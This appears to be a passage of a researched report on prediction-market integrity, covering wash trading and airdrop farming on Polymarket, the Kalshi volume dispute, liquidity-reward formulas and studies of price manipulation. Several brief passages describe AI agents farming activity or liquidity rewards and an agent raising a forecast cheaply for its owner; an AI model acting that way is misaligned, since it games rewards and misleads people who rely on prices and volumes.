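The method flags 24.2% of the 29 billion shares traded on Polymarket up to October 2025. Flagged trading started to climb in July 2024 and peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December. It had fallen below 5% by May 2025 and stayed there for most of the summer, but was back at about 20% in early October, when the data end.

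The December peak is probably partly due to honest traders leaving. The Block reported that Polymarket's open interest, the value of outstanding shares in markets that have not settled, dropped 64% after the US presidential election. If wash trades account for 30 of every 100 shares traded and all other trading falls from 70 shares to 20, wash trading doubles from 30% to 60% of volume even though the amount of it hasn't changed.

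The percentage was 45% in sports, 17% in elections, 12% in other politics and 3% in cryptocurrency prices. Fewer than 10% of markets had any flagged trades, and in most of the 50 largest the percentage was either above 90% or below 10%. A contract on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election was the fifth largest in Polymarket's history by shares traded, with 326.5 million shares worth only $2.6 million. The algorithm flags 98.5% of those shares.

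A few people could sometimes account for much of a category's trading. Sirolly and colleagues followed transfers between wallets and found a network of 1,028 wallets, including the MAY group, whose funds traced back to a single wallet called "fengchu". That wallet had sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours. The network traded $407 million worth of shares, mostly in sports, and in one week of autumn 2024 it accounted for 70% of the dollar volume in all sports markets. It lost $511 in total, or about 50 cents per wallet. For Olas agents, the activity reward had to cover the price of forecasts and any trading losses. For this network, an airdrop worth 51 cents per wallet would have covered the losses, though the owner also had to find the capital and write the scripts.

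The study also reports that 14% of wallets did more than half of their trading in flagged trades. This percentage is a poor guide to how many people were involved. Two of the groups that Sirolly and colleagues identified, "Lander" and "TenChar", together contain 152,000 wallets. If each group has one owner, very few people could own most of the suspect wallets on Polymarket. Opening so many wallets makes sense if the farmer expects an airdrop to give every eligible wallet a minimum amount or to cap the amount per wallet.

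### How far to trust the estimate

Nobody has a list of proven wash trades on Polymarket, so Sirolly and colleagues cannot say what fraction of their flags are correct. They offer several indirect checks instead.

The most persuasive evidence comes from the period before June 2024. With a fixed threshold of 0.8 or higher, the algorithm flags almost nothing in those months, although people and market-making programs were already trading. If it regularly misclassified ordinary traders as wash traders, it should have done so then too. The flagged wallets also show suspicious behavior that the algorithm does not take into account. Among wallets that closed at least one position, 44% of the high scorers typically did so in under a minute, compared with 6% of the low scorers. 96% of the high scorers typically sold within a cent of their purchase price, compared with 35% of the low scorers.

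The transfers between wallets are good evidence too, since people rarely send money to strangers they happen to trade with. The algorithm flags 99.9% of the trading inside the fengchu network. But the researchers found many of their other test groups partly by looking for wallets that traded mainly with one another, which is close to what the algorithm scores highly, so those groups may make its success rate look better than it is. The researchers also chose the lowest permitted threshold and the 10% limit partly because the results matched visually obvious clusters. A stricter fixed threshold of 0.99 flags 18.0% of shares and a looser one of 0.9 flags 29.2%, so "about a quarter" is a reasonable summary of a range rather than a measurement.

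The algorithm can also miss wash trading, and it flags none of the trades in a scheme run by a wallet called "monasa". The wallet bought 15,169 shares in a contract on whether the SPD, FDP and Greens would form the next German government. It sold about 12,000 of them to three wallets at 0.2 cents, bought them back at 0.1 cents, and repeated this 280 times with a new trio each time, for a total of 6.7 million shares. The partner wallets were all created within the same 18 minutes.

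Sirolly and colleagues point to the buffer of at least 3,000 shares that monasa kept throughout. A wallet that never closes a position starts with a score of 0 and can never rise above ½, so none of its trades can count as suspicious. If its partners close everything and trade only with wallets like it, it ends with a score of 1/3 and they end with 2/3, the same pattern as honest customers and their market maker. The buffer may not be the whole explanation, because monasa sold its remaining shares to other traders over the following nine days.

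Other owners disguised their wash trading in different ways. The 514 wallets of a group that the study calls "Fantasy" mixed in some genuine trades, left a few shares unsold, and sometimes held large opposite bets until settlement. In a contract on a Mets–Yankees baseball game, a wallet called Mazric won a large sum and another, Therzia, lost the same amount. The average wallet in the group gained or lost $17,134, while the group as a whole made $1,347. The algorithm still caught 94% of the group's trading. These offsetting results are a serious problem for anyone who judges forecasters by their profits, because a wallet with an impressive record may be paired with another that took all the losses.

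Some farming may not count as wash trading. In one market, 3,866 small wallets bought shares at 99.6 cents from what looked like ordinary market makers and sold them back at 99.5 cents, losing a tenth of a cent per share to build a trading history. The market makers earned that difference, so the scheme did not necessarily need their cooperation, and the algorithm generally does not flag such trades.

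These misses may be small in total. The monasa group and "TwoTrade", another group that largely went undetected, together traded 103 million shares, less than 0.4% of the total. False positives could become a bigger concern as bots do more of the trading. Independent bots that all buy and sell within minutes, mostly with one another, would have high scores and little spillover, the pattern the algorithm flags. The low figure for cryptocurrency markets, where fast automated trading is common, suggests that false positives were not yet a large problem in 2025.

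### Why other estimates differ

In October 2024, more than a year before the Columbia study, Schwartz reported that the crypto research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the volume in the presidential election market. Chaos Labs took the high-volume traders, removed those who looked like market makers, and examined how closely the others' buying matched their selling and how small their holdings were relative to their trading. A second firm, Inca Digital, attributed a "significant portion" of the volume to potential wash trading.

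The Columbia algorithm flags nothing in the two largest parts of that market, the contracts on Trump and Harris winning, because its rule is to report zero when no threshold brings the spillover down to 10%. The zero is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that there was no wash trading. In such a busy market, outsiders are more likely to intercept wash orders, and many honest traders also close their positions before the vote. Chaos Labs had no such rule, so it could give a number, but its published description doesn't explain how it distinguished wash traders from busy speculators. If a third of the volume in those two contracts was wash trading, Polymarket's overall figure would rise from 24% to about 27%.

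Three later studies measured wash trading while investigating other questions. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, counted a trade as suspect if a wallet traded with itself, or if two wallets traded and then swapped roles within 128 blockchain blocks, roughly four minutes. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, removed purchases by wallets that dealt with very few partners. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, used the Columbia algorithm but computed the scores only from the markets they were studying, which were mainly about geopolitical conflicts.

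| Estimate | Trades covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos Labs, in Schwartz | Presidential market, to October 2024 | About one third of volume |
| Sirolly and colleagues | All markets, November 2022 to October 2025 | 24.2% of shares |
| Dubach | 600 markets, 28 February to 27 March 2026 | 0.97% of trading in the median market |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | All markets, to March 2026 | 3.9% of dollars spent |
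| Fan and colleagues | Selected markets, to September 2026 | 13.8% of shares |

The 0.97% and the 24% measure different things. Dubach's figure is a median across markets, and the Columbia algorithm's median is zero because it finds wash trading in fewer than a tenth of markets. Dubach also calls his test a lower bound, because it misses any scheme in which each wallet passes the shares on to a new partner. Sirolly and colleagues describe one such scheme, in which 95 shares went through 985 trades among 16 wallets. Even so, Dubach's test put one market at 22.2%. His four weeks of data came more than a year after the December 2024 peak, so part of the gap could reflect a real decline.

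Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measured trading in dollars, so trades at a tenth of a cent count for little. The TenChar wallets traded 188 million shares worth about $1 million. The researchers' test squares the fraction of a wallet's volume that went to each partner and adds up the results, so a wallet with one partner scores 1 and a wallet with two equal partners scores 0.5, the cut-off. It excludes 17.7% of all wallets. Many of these may belong to innocent newcomers, because someone who has made a single purchase has had only one partner. A hub like monasa, with 1,811 partners, would easily avoid exclusion.

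Fan and colleagues included only chosen markets, which changes the mix of trading they measured. This matters because sports had the highest rates in the Columbia data. The restriction also changes the scores, because a wallet that holds its shares to the end in every sports market may appear to close all its positions when only its geopolitical trades count. This second effect could push the estimate in either direction. Their 13.8% fits reasonably well with the Columbia figures for elections and politics, but it covers a different period and doesn't confirm them.

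### Polymarket's response, fees and the token

Polymarket responded to Chaos Labs and Inca Digital by saying that its terms of use prohibit market manipulation and that its transparency lets the market decide. *Polymarket volume inflated by 'artificial' activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025) reports that when the first version of the Columbia study appeared in November 2025, a Polymarket representative had no immediate comment and said the company was reviewing it. Sirolly and colleagues do not suggest that Polymarket was behind the trades. They think it may have acted against them, because flagged trading fell sharply in spring 2025, but the farmers could equally have learned to avoid the patterns that the algorithm detects.

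The link to an airdrop is plausible but unproven. Sirolly told Beyoud that peaks in genuine trading follow news about the events, while peaks in wash trading are more likely to follow rumours about a token. The timing fits only loosely. Press reports that Polymarket was considering a token appeared in September 2024, two months after flagged trading began to rise, and the founder's public hint of 8 October 2025 came after the autumn surge had started. Rumours may have circulated among traders much earlier. Some owners may also have wanted to push a contract up Polymarket's home page, which ranks markets by 24-hour volume by default.

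Later in October 2025, the company's marketing chief confirmed that a token and an airdrop would follow Polymarket's return to the United States. A year later, the press still described token rewards as "potential", which suggests that the airdrop had not yet happened. A confirmed airdrop with an unknown date and formula is a strong incentive to farm, because traders can't calculate how much activity is enough and are safer producing more of every kind.

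Fees, on the other hand, have changed. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, whose data run to March 2026, distinguish markets with reported fees from those without, so trading was no longer free everywhere. Even a small fee makes a large difference to a farmer. A charge of 0.1% on the $407 million that the fengchu network traded would have come to $407,000, compared with the $511 it actually lost. A fee based on value does much less to stop people from trading shares that cost a tenth of a cent. (Polymarket also pays traders for keeping offers open, which is a separate activity reward with its own ways of being farmed.)

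### Trading after the race is over

In October 2026, *Wired* reported that two Polymarket markets, on elections in Ethiopia and Romania, had generated more than $600 million in volume, mostly in contracts on outsiders who lost. Slashdot quotes the report in *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026). According to the headline, all of this trading happened after the races ended, but the quoted passage doesn't break the volume down by date. Researchers identified $284 million in questionable trades on the Ethiopian election. In the Romanian market, suspected wash trading made up 99.6% of the volume during some periods.

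In the Ethiopian case, Polymarket told *Wired* that it had "immediately flagged this activity, investigated, and blocked the accounts from trading." It did not explain why the trades had continued for months. Later that month, Utah Public Radio's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reported dozens of election inquiries by the company.

Some trading after an event is normal, because a market doesn't close when the news breaks. Someone has to propose the outcome to UMA, the system that settles Polymarket's contracts, and anyone can then challenge the proposal by putting up a deposit. Fortune (2024) described a two-hour window for challenges after the US presidential election, with a vote of UMA's token holders if there is a dispute. This procedure can explain a delay of hours or days, but a contract on Ana Birchall winning the Romanian presidency, which opened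 in January 2025, settled on 31 December, more than seven months after the final round of voting. Polycoach's *Will Ana Birchall win the Romanian presidential election?* lists the contract's total volume as $15.6 million, yet the top wallet on its list of winners had traded about $3,000.

A person can have an honest reason to trade in such a market. Someone holding winning shares may sell them at 99.8 cents to get the money now, and the buyer earns 0.2 cents for waiting. The result may also change. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after the votes had been counted, so a trader who bought a beaten candidate's shares for a fraction of a cent that week was not necessarily foolish. Such trades can be sincere, but they reflect beliefs about courts, settlement rules and the value of getting paid sooner, and are very weak evidence of what anyone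 expected voters to do.

Those motives can hardly produce hundreds of millions of dollars in volume on candidates who have lost. A farmer, however, has good reasons to prefer a contract whose outcome is known. The price barely moves, so the farmer loses almost nothing if someone else intercepts an order, and few other people are around to do so. Losing shares are also very cheap. If the $284 million for Ethiopia is a count of shares that traded at a tenth of a cent, only $284,000 changed hands. If the farmers traded the other side, at 99.9 cents, about $284 million changed hands, but the risk was still negligible. In both cases, volume is highest on the contracts whose outcome is least uncertain.

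In many of the markets that Sirolly and colleagues examined, volume jumped during the wash trading while the price hardly moved, so the wash trading doesn't mean that Polymarket's prices were wrong. It does harm when readers take a large volume to mean that many people have put money behind the price. Sirolly and colleagues recommend using open interest instead, because passing the same shares back and forth doesn't increase it. An owner can still inflate open interest by buying both sides of a bet, as MAY20 and MAY175 did, but the money then stays tied up while the position is open.

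## Payments for standing offers and the Kalshi dispute of 2026

Market makers keep an offer to buy and an offer to sell open so that others can trade immediately, and exchanges often pay them to do this. This payment can go to a market maker that never trades, unlike Olas's activity reward, which agents earn by sending requests.

### Why exchanges pay

A market maker normally earns the spread, the gap between its buying price and its selling price. Suppose it offers to buy Yes contracts at 49 cents and sell them at 51. If one customer sells to it and another buys from it, it makes 2 cents and holds no contracts. If news makes the contract worth 70 cents and a fast trader buys at 51 before the market maker can react, the market maker loses 19 cents, which takes almost ten ordinary pairs of trades to earn back.

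In a quiet market those ten pairs may never come, so the market maker widens its spread or leaves. The sponsor of an LMSR market solves this by covering an automated trader's losses. Other exchanges pay trading firms to take the risk.

Kalshi, a regulated US exchange best known for its prediction markets, gives an example of such a deal in *The Facts Behind Kalshi's Perpetuals Volume* (2026). A firm receives $100,000 a month for keeping open an offer to buy and an offer to sell. Each offer must be worth at least $5,000, the two prices can be no more than 0.1% apart, and both offers must stay open for at least 95% of every hour. For an asset that costs $3,000, offers to buy at $2,998.50 and sell at $3,001.50 would meet the price requirement.

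That comes to about $139 an hour, whether or not anyone trades. The firm can also be absent for three minutes of every hour, long enough to sit out a scheduled announcement, when its customers may need it most.

### Polymarket's formula

Polymarket has its makers compete for a daily pool of money in each market that it subsidises. According to Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, each contract in an open order scores

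S = ((v − s)/v)² · b

where s is the order's distance in cents from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, v is the largest distance that still counts, and b is a multiplier for live games. An order halfway to the limit scores a quarter of what it would score at the midpoint.

Polymarket adds up the scores for offers to buy Yes or sell No (Q₁) and for offers to sell Yes or buy No (Q₂). While the midpoint is between 0.10 and 0.90, the maker's score is

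Q = max(min(Q₁, Q₂), Q₁/3, Q₂/3)

so a maker with offers on only one side gets a third of the credit. Nearer to 0 or 1, one-sided offers earn nothing. Polymarket takes a sample once a minute, at a random moment, and divides the pool according to each maker's share of the scores over the day.

In a hypothetical market with a midpoint of 0.50, a limit of 3 cents, a multiplier of 1 and a pool of $100 a day, Agent A offers to buy 200 Yes contracts at 49 cents and to sell 200 at 51. Agent B offers to buy 300 at 49 and does not offer to sell. Every order is one cent from the midpoint, so each contract scores (2/3)², or 0.444.

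| Agent | Q₁ | Q₂ | Score | Daily reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.9 | 88.9 | 88.9 | $66.67 |
| B | 133.3 | 0 | 44.4 | $33.33 |

The calculation doesn't depend on the outcome or on what either agent believes. If A thinks the event has a 70% chance, it expects to lose 19 cents on each contract it sells at 51 cents. But withdrawing that offer would lower its score to 29.6 and its reward to $40, so the offer earns A $26.67 a day. A does better to leave the offer up as long as it expects to sell fewer than about 140 contracts a day at that price. An evaluator who read A's offers as a forecast would record a probability of 0.50, although A believes the probability is 0.70.

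The formula gives no reason to wash trade, because completed trades earn nothing. Opening more wallets doesn't help either. Splitting the orders evenly between two wallets earns the same total as keeping them in one, and putting the buying offers in one wallet and the selling offers in another loses a third of the score. The random sampling makes it hard to post offers just for the moment of measurement. In some sports markets, once the game has started, an incoming order has to wait before it can match, and an offer counts only after it has been open for that long. Otherwise a maker could earn credit for offers that it withdrew before anyone could accept them.

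A farmer's best remaining option is a market without competitors. If A were the only maker, it would collect the whole $100 even with the smallest orders that qualify. With a minimum of 100 contracts, A would tie up about $98 in offers to buy 100 Yes and 100 No contracts at 49 cents each. The lack of competition should attract other makers quickly, but until they arrive, the payment buys very little liquidity.

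Gemini's *Liquidity Rewards Program*, which covers another prediction market, also credits open orders "whether or not they fill" and caps the order size that counts toward the credit.

### One trade size, over and over

In September 2026, people on X accused Kalshi of exaggerating its trading volume. The disputed trades were in an Ethereum perpetual future, not in forecasts. This contract follows the price of ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, and has no expiry date. Kalshi had only recently started offering perpetual futures. Lowenstein's *CFTC Approves US Bitcoin Perpetual Futures Contract and Issues Related Guidance* (2026) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, approved Kalshi's bitcoin contract on 29 May.

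A perpetual future never settles as a yes or a no, so nobody can give its traders a Brier score. But its payments raise the same question as those in a prediction market. In both, an exchange pays firms to keep offers open, other traders accept those offers, and outsiders have to decide whether the resulting volume reflects anyone's opinion.

The Defiant's *One Size Dominates Kalshi's ETH Perp Volume* (2026) examined 120,000 trades from Kalshi's public data feed. Nearly half of the trades, making up 63% of the dollar volume, were for the same dollar amount. Each of these must have been at least 1.7 times as large as the average of the rest, so they were not small trades used as padding. Crypto Briefing (2026) reported that the pattern lasted for hours, that the dollar value stayed fixed while the price of ether moved, and that other Kalshi perpetuals had similar patterns.

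A fixed dollar size strongly suggests that a computer program was on at least one side of the trade. It doesn't show whether that program was a simple bot or an AI model, and it is weaker evidence of wash trading than it looks. Kalshi's example sets the minimum offer in dollars, so a maker who wants to risk as little as possible would post exactly the minimum and replace it after each trade, adjusting the number of contracts as ether's price moved. If takers (the traders who accept standing offers) usually bought or sold the whole amount, the record would show many trades of the same dollar size. A wash trading script could produce the same record.

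Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart with the network method that worked on Polymarket, because it requires knowing who traded with whom. Crypto Briefing pointed out that Kalshi's public data do not identify the participants.

### Kalshi's defence

Kalshi replied on 22 September that the accusations were misleading in some cases and false in others. It said that its programmes pay for liquidity, not volume, that its system blocks traders from trading with themselves, and that its fee rebates never exceed the fees paid. It also said that the market maker consistently lost on the disputed trades, while the winners were hundreds of different traders.

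The claim about liquidity is right about the maker's incentives, since a flat fee pays the maker nothing extra for one more trade. But a flat fee can still finance a lot of volume. Suppose the maker offers to sell at $3,001.50 and the price on a larger exchange jumps to $3,003. A fast trader who buys $5,000 worth gains $2.50 at the maker's expense. A maker that receives $100,000 a month could take that $2.50 loss 40,000 times before losing money overall, which would add $200 million to the recorded volume.

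Some programmes count trading volume. Polymarket distributes $75,000 a day for its own perpetual futures, under rules set out in a separate *Liquidity Rewards* page for perpetuals. An account needs at least 1% of the past week's maker volume to qualify, and a larger share, up to 25%, raises its score. A maker at 25% scores about 72% more than a maker at 1% with identical offers, which gives makers a reason to arrange trades with friends. Polymarket excludes trades within one account or between accounts that it knows belong together, but this rule misses connections that Polymarket doesn't know about. Kalshi's flat fee is safer in this respect, although Kalshi says only that its incentives are "largely" flat fees.

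The block on self-trading stops only the simplest wash trades. Two accounts with different names can still trade by arrangement, though Kalshi says it bans this and watches for it. Kalshi can see the accounts behind each trade, so it is much better placed than an outsider to catch such arrangements. Its statement therefore deserves some credence, but readers cannot verify it.

Since July, self-clearing members, mostly professional firms that trade without a broker, have received a rebate of their fees on perpetual futures at the end of each month. The rebate cannot exceed the fees, so two members who pass a position back and forth neither make nor lose money. It therefore removes a deterrent to such trades, as free trading did on Polymarket, but doesn't supply a motive for them. The rebate also encourages genuine trades on tiny price differences. If the fee on a $5,000 trade were $1, a trader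 would ignore a gain of 50 cents, but would take it if the fee were refunded.

### What a steady loss proves

Kalshi's most interesting argument is that wash trading should increase volume without either side making or losing money. Here the takers kept winning and the maker kept losing, which Kalshi regards as a sign of genuine economic activity.

The loss alone doesn't establish that, because the winning and losing accounts can belong to the same group, as with the "Fantasy" wallets on Polymarket. Independence between the winners and the loser would rule out a scheme of this kind. Hundreds of distinct takers make a common owner much less likely, especially on an exchange that can check identities. But a few takers could still account for most of the trading. For example, three firms could make up 95% of the volume and 300 others the rest. Kalshi could answer most of the remaining doubts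 by publishing the largest takers' share of the volume and confirming that none of them has financial ties to the maker.

Even if all the takers were independent, the maker's losses would not show that the two sides disagreed about what ether was worth. Kalshi says both sides wanted the trades "because they disagreed on the fair price", but it also says a maker in the programme has to stay in the market "even when they're entering trades they don't want". The second description better fits a maker that keeps losing. A trader that loses thousands of times to faster opponents should improve its prices, ask for a wider spread or stop, unless someone is paying it to carry on.

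Leaving other costs aside, the maker stays as long as the monthly fee Kalshi pays it exceeds its expected trading loss. If the fee is $100,000 and the loss is $60,000, the maker earns $40,000 even though its offers are mispriced in a predictable way. The takers gain the other $60,000, so Kalshi's fee funds both gains. The maker may agree with the takers about the price of ether a second after each trade, once its own data are up to date.

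A maker with a real opinion might instead offer more than the minimum, keep the positions it acquired rather than cancel them out on another exchange, or continue making offers after the fee ended. Losing its own money would also be better evidence of conviction, though slow software sometimes causes such losses too.

The takers' side is more informative. They profited from the view that Kalshi's price was out of line, and they were usually right. But ether trades on many exchanges, so that view may have been just a price copied from another exchange a fraction of a second earlier. In an LMSR market on an election, the sponsor's subsidy can pay someone to find out something new, but here much of the money may have gone to whoever had the fastest connection.

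Trades between this maker and independent takers were not wash trades, because they changed both sides' positions. (Kalshi's own definition, entering positions that traders don't actually want, would cover many of the maker's trades if one took it literally.)

Critics can accept all of this and still make a good case that genuine trades can add up to a misleading total. If a subsidised maker keeps replacing the same offer and fast traders keep taking it, the volume depends more on the fee and the maker's speed than on how many people want to trade ether on Kalshi. The dispute grew out of a chart that ranked companies by their share of volume, although Kalshi notes that the chart covered prediction markets and not perpetuals. Kalshi's comparison with similar programmes at CME and Nasdaq shows that such payments are normal, but they can still inflate a company's ranking.

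By early December 2026, the CFTC had not announced any finding on the ether trades. Kalshi had filed its rebate programme with the regulator, so the terms are public, but the filing doesn't show how traders used them. In a separate court case that autumn, an industry group claimed that the CFTC could not approve perpetuals on single stocks. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Kalshi Stock Perpetuals Face Suit as Judge Doubts CFTC Authority* that the judge thought the group likely to win but refused to halt trading.

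### Reading a subsidised market

A market maker with no opinion about an event may still help other people trade on theirs. Suppose a trader thinks the event has a 55% chance of happening. If the maker buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, the trader stays out, and the price doesn't reflect her view. If a subsidy narrows the offers to 49 and 51, she can buy at 51 and expect to gain 4 cents. The maker then raises its prices, because the purchase suggests that somebody thought 51 was too low. Dubach makes the more general point that as trading costs rise, prices reflect less of a small piece of information.

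An agent that posts standing offers only for the reward is farming, but the exchange still gets the offers it paid for. Counting those offers as another forecast would be a mistake.

The price of a subsidised contract can therefore be a good forecast if informed people have traded against the offers. A new contract with offers at 49 and 51 and no trades shows only where the market maker started. A price deserves more weight if it has moved after purchases by many separate traders, or if it comes from a market whose past prices matched how often events happened.

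Depth, the quantity on offer near the current price, indicates what it would cost to trade now. It doesn't measure confidence. A market maker can post $5,000 on each side because a contract requires it, and withdraw both offers when news arrives or the payment stops.

Volume is the hardest of the three to interpret because it combines trades by informed traders, customers who want to hold a position, and fast traders picking off outdated offers. Open interest and the number of independent traders are better guides to demand. Measures of a trader's skill should exclude rewards and rebates. A market maker that loses $60,000 on trades but finishes $40,000 ahead after rewards and rebates is profitable despite pricing poorly.

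When a payment ends, outsiders can try to measure its effect. One August, Polymarket set aside up to $1 million for makers, the traders who post standing offers, in contracts on cryptocurrency prices over five minutes, fifteen minutes or four hours. Of that, $550,000 was for the five-minute contracts. Polymarket introduced the payments while it was changing how those contracts settle, so comparing August with July would mix the two effects, and comparing it with September would be better. If there were fewer standing offers in September but prices were just as accurate, the subsidy had made trading easier without improving the forecasts.

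## Trades placed to move a price or an outcome

Wash traders and subsidised market makers can collect their payments wherever the price ends up, but a manipulator wants a particular price or outcome. For example, a campaign may buy contracts on its own candidate to make him look like the favourite, and someone who has bet that Bitcoin will rise may buy Bitcoin to push up its price. Both take real positions in the market.

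Many economists have considered this a minor problem, because anyone who pushes a price away from its proper level gives others a chance to profit by pushing it back.

### The manipulator as a subsidy

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the Yes price is $0.60 in an LMSR market with b = 100. A manipulator who buys Yes until the price reaches $0.80 expects to lose $10.46, because he pays between 60 and 80 cents each for contracts worth 60 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance can then buy No until the Yes price returns to $0.60, and expects to gain the $10.46 that the manipulator expects to lose.

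Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argued that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In their model, one trader wants the price to be close to a private target, and the others know this but don't know the target. If they expect him to push the price up by five points, they subtract five points, so the expected push has no effect. But his actual target may differ from what they expect, which makes the price noisier. Noise raises the profits of well-informed traders, so more people have a reason to become informed.

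According to *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post that summarises the argument, a manipulator's purchase can make a price worse if nobody else changes what they do. The benefit comes from people who did their research beforehand because they expected to trade against manipulators.

The argument holds only if some traders know roughly what the price should be, have enough money to move it back, and notice the change in time. They must also recognise the change as manipulation. If they think the manipulator knows something they don't, they may raise their own estimates instead of trading against him.

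If the manipulator in the example had stopped at 0.65, the reward for correcting the price would have been only 54 cents. That push is a quarter as large but leaves about a twentieth of the profit, so small distortions may survive because correcting them isn't worth the effort.

### Attacks on election markets

On 15 October 2004, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 points out of 100 within minutes on TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin. TradeSports confirmed that a single investor was responsible. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, found that three minutes after the selling ended, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. The price had taken about 45 minutes to recover from a 13-point drop a month earlier.

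The October seller would have lost more than a tenth of the investment by buying the contracts back immediately. But the attack required only about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. The price corrected quickly, but too late to prevent the headlines, which the seller may have wanted.

Nobody outside the exchange knew why the investor sold. To study trades they knew contained no information, Rhode and Strumpf made their own in the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign. This small academic exchange let people stake between $5 and $500, and about a thousand were active in its presidential markets. One of the researchers made 11 trades, about ten days apart, and used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to decide which party to back. The trades totaled $3,116,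 about 2% of all trading in those markets, and took place late in the evening, when few people were watching.

Iowa had two markets that depended on the same votes, one paying out on who received the most votes and the other on each candidate's share. On seven occasions, Rhode and Strumpf traded in only one of them, which let them use the other as a comparison. If other traders had thought the purchases reflected news, prices should have moved in both markets.

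Across all 11 trades, the targeted contracts gained about 4% in the first half hour. Half of the gain was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve. Prices in the comparison market hardly moved, which suggests that other traders didn't treat the purchases as news. The trades in the second half of the campaign moved prices by 8%, and the change took a full day to fade, even though the market had grown. Trades placed in both markets at once, which look more like the work of someone with inside information, had the same effect.

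Rhode and Strumpf also collected 3,701 daily prices from New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, when party officials bet openly and newspapers often printed bettors' names. They found 19 occasions when someone publicly accused a party of manipulating the odds. In presidential races, the price jumped by about 3.5 points on the day of the alleged attack and was back in its earlier range two days later. When they included races for governor and mayor, prices after alleged Democratic attacks were still somewhat high five days later. This is the weakest part of their evidence, because an accusation doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the odds, and real news may have moved them.

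### Five points on Manifold

Eleven trades on one election are enough to show that prices mostly recover, but too few to reliably detect a small effect that lasts for weeks. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on Manifold, where users create their own markets and trade in a currency called mana. At the time, users could turn 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity but couldn't cash it out. Most users are people, but bots that look for mispriced contracts do much of the trading.

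Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. In one group they bought Yes until the price rose five points, in another they bought No until it fell five points, and in the third they did nothing. Each market had at least ten traders, and the average was 27. They then compared prices in the Yes and No groups.

| Time after the trades | Gap between the groups | Portion undone |
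|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. In markets with at least the median number of traders, a third of it disappeared in the first week, compared with 17% in the others. Where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site where traders could find a second forecast, 47% disappeared in a week, compared with 23% elsewhere. The Metaculus difference is only weakly significant, because fewer than a tenth of the questions were on both sites.

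Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a model of cautious traders who hold different beliefs. In a simulation with 11 such traders, the price recovers only about 40% of the way from a five-point push, because each of them has limited money and stops buying when the risk becomes too large. With more traders it recovers further and faster. They also let traders learn from the price. If p is the market price and π is a trader's own estimate, the new estimate is

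π′ = λp + (1 − λ)π

where λ is the weight on the price. With λ = 0.2, a trader who believed 0.50 moves to 0.51 after someone pushes the price to 0.55. With λ = 1, everybody adopts the manipulated price and it never recovers.

On TradeSports, the size of the push probably helped the price recover, because a fall from 54 to 10 in a few minutes is obviously suspicious, while a move from 50 to 55 could easily be right. Size can't explain the quick recovery in Iowa. Half an hour after those trades, prices had moved by only about 2.5 cents in the winner market and 0.3 cents in the vote-share market, both less than the push on Manifold. A likelier reason is that about a thousand people were active in the Iowa markets and could check prices against polls and a second market on the same votes. Traders also had very little to gain from correcting the Manifold prices. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any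 market that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by five points. If 50 was the right price, a trader who spent $2 to bring it back from 55 would buy No contracts at an average of about 47.5 cents and expect to gain about 10 cents, possibly after months.

The effect also appeared with real money. In a second experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi spent an average of $15.72 per market to move prices by four points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. Other traders again pushed prices part of the way back, but the average price in the Yes group stayed above that in the No group throughout the roughly one week that the researchers could observe.

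If an agent's owner wants a forecast to look slightly higher, the agent can probably raise it cheaply in a small market, but in a busy election market the owner would have to keep paying to keep it there.

### Pushing the price of Bitcoin

Traders can do little about who wins a presidential election, but they have much more influence over a contract that depends on a market price at a particular second. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period at or above its starting price. A new one opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August, Polymarket settled each contract on a single price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

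Suppose Bitcoin is slightly below its opening price ten seconds before the end, and Up contracts cost 8 cents. A trader who has bought 20,000 of them for $1,600 now buys $1 million of Bitcoin. If that lifts the price above the opening level, her contracts pay $20,000. She then sells the Bitcoin at a loss of, say, $1,000. If the push works 34% of the time, she gains $4,200 on average.

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After these contracts launched, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each period, relative to the rest of the period, was about 50% larger than before. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in periods when the Polymarket contract was still close to even odds as in other periods. In those near-even periods, about a quarter of the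 price movement reversed within ten seconds after the close, whereas price movements caused by real news normally last.

To find the periods most likely to contain a push, Dai and colleagues divided the net Bitcoin buying or selling in the final ten seconds by its typical size in earlier ten-second intervals of the same period. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 periods out of 16,073, as manipulated. In periods when Polymarket traders gave one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close, that side normally lost 1% of the time. It lost 34% of the time when a push went against it. (A large Bitcoin order can change the result whatever the buyer's motive, so this figure shows that the pushes worked, not that anyone intended them to.)

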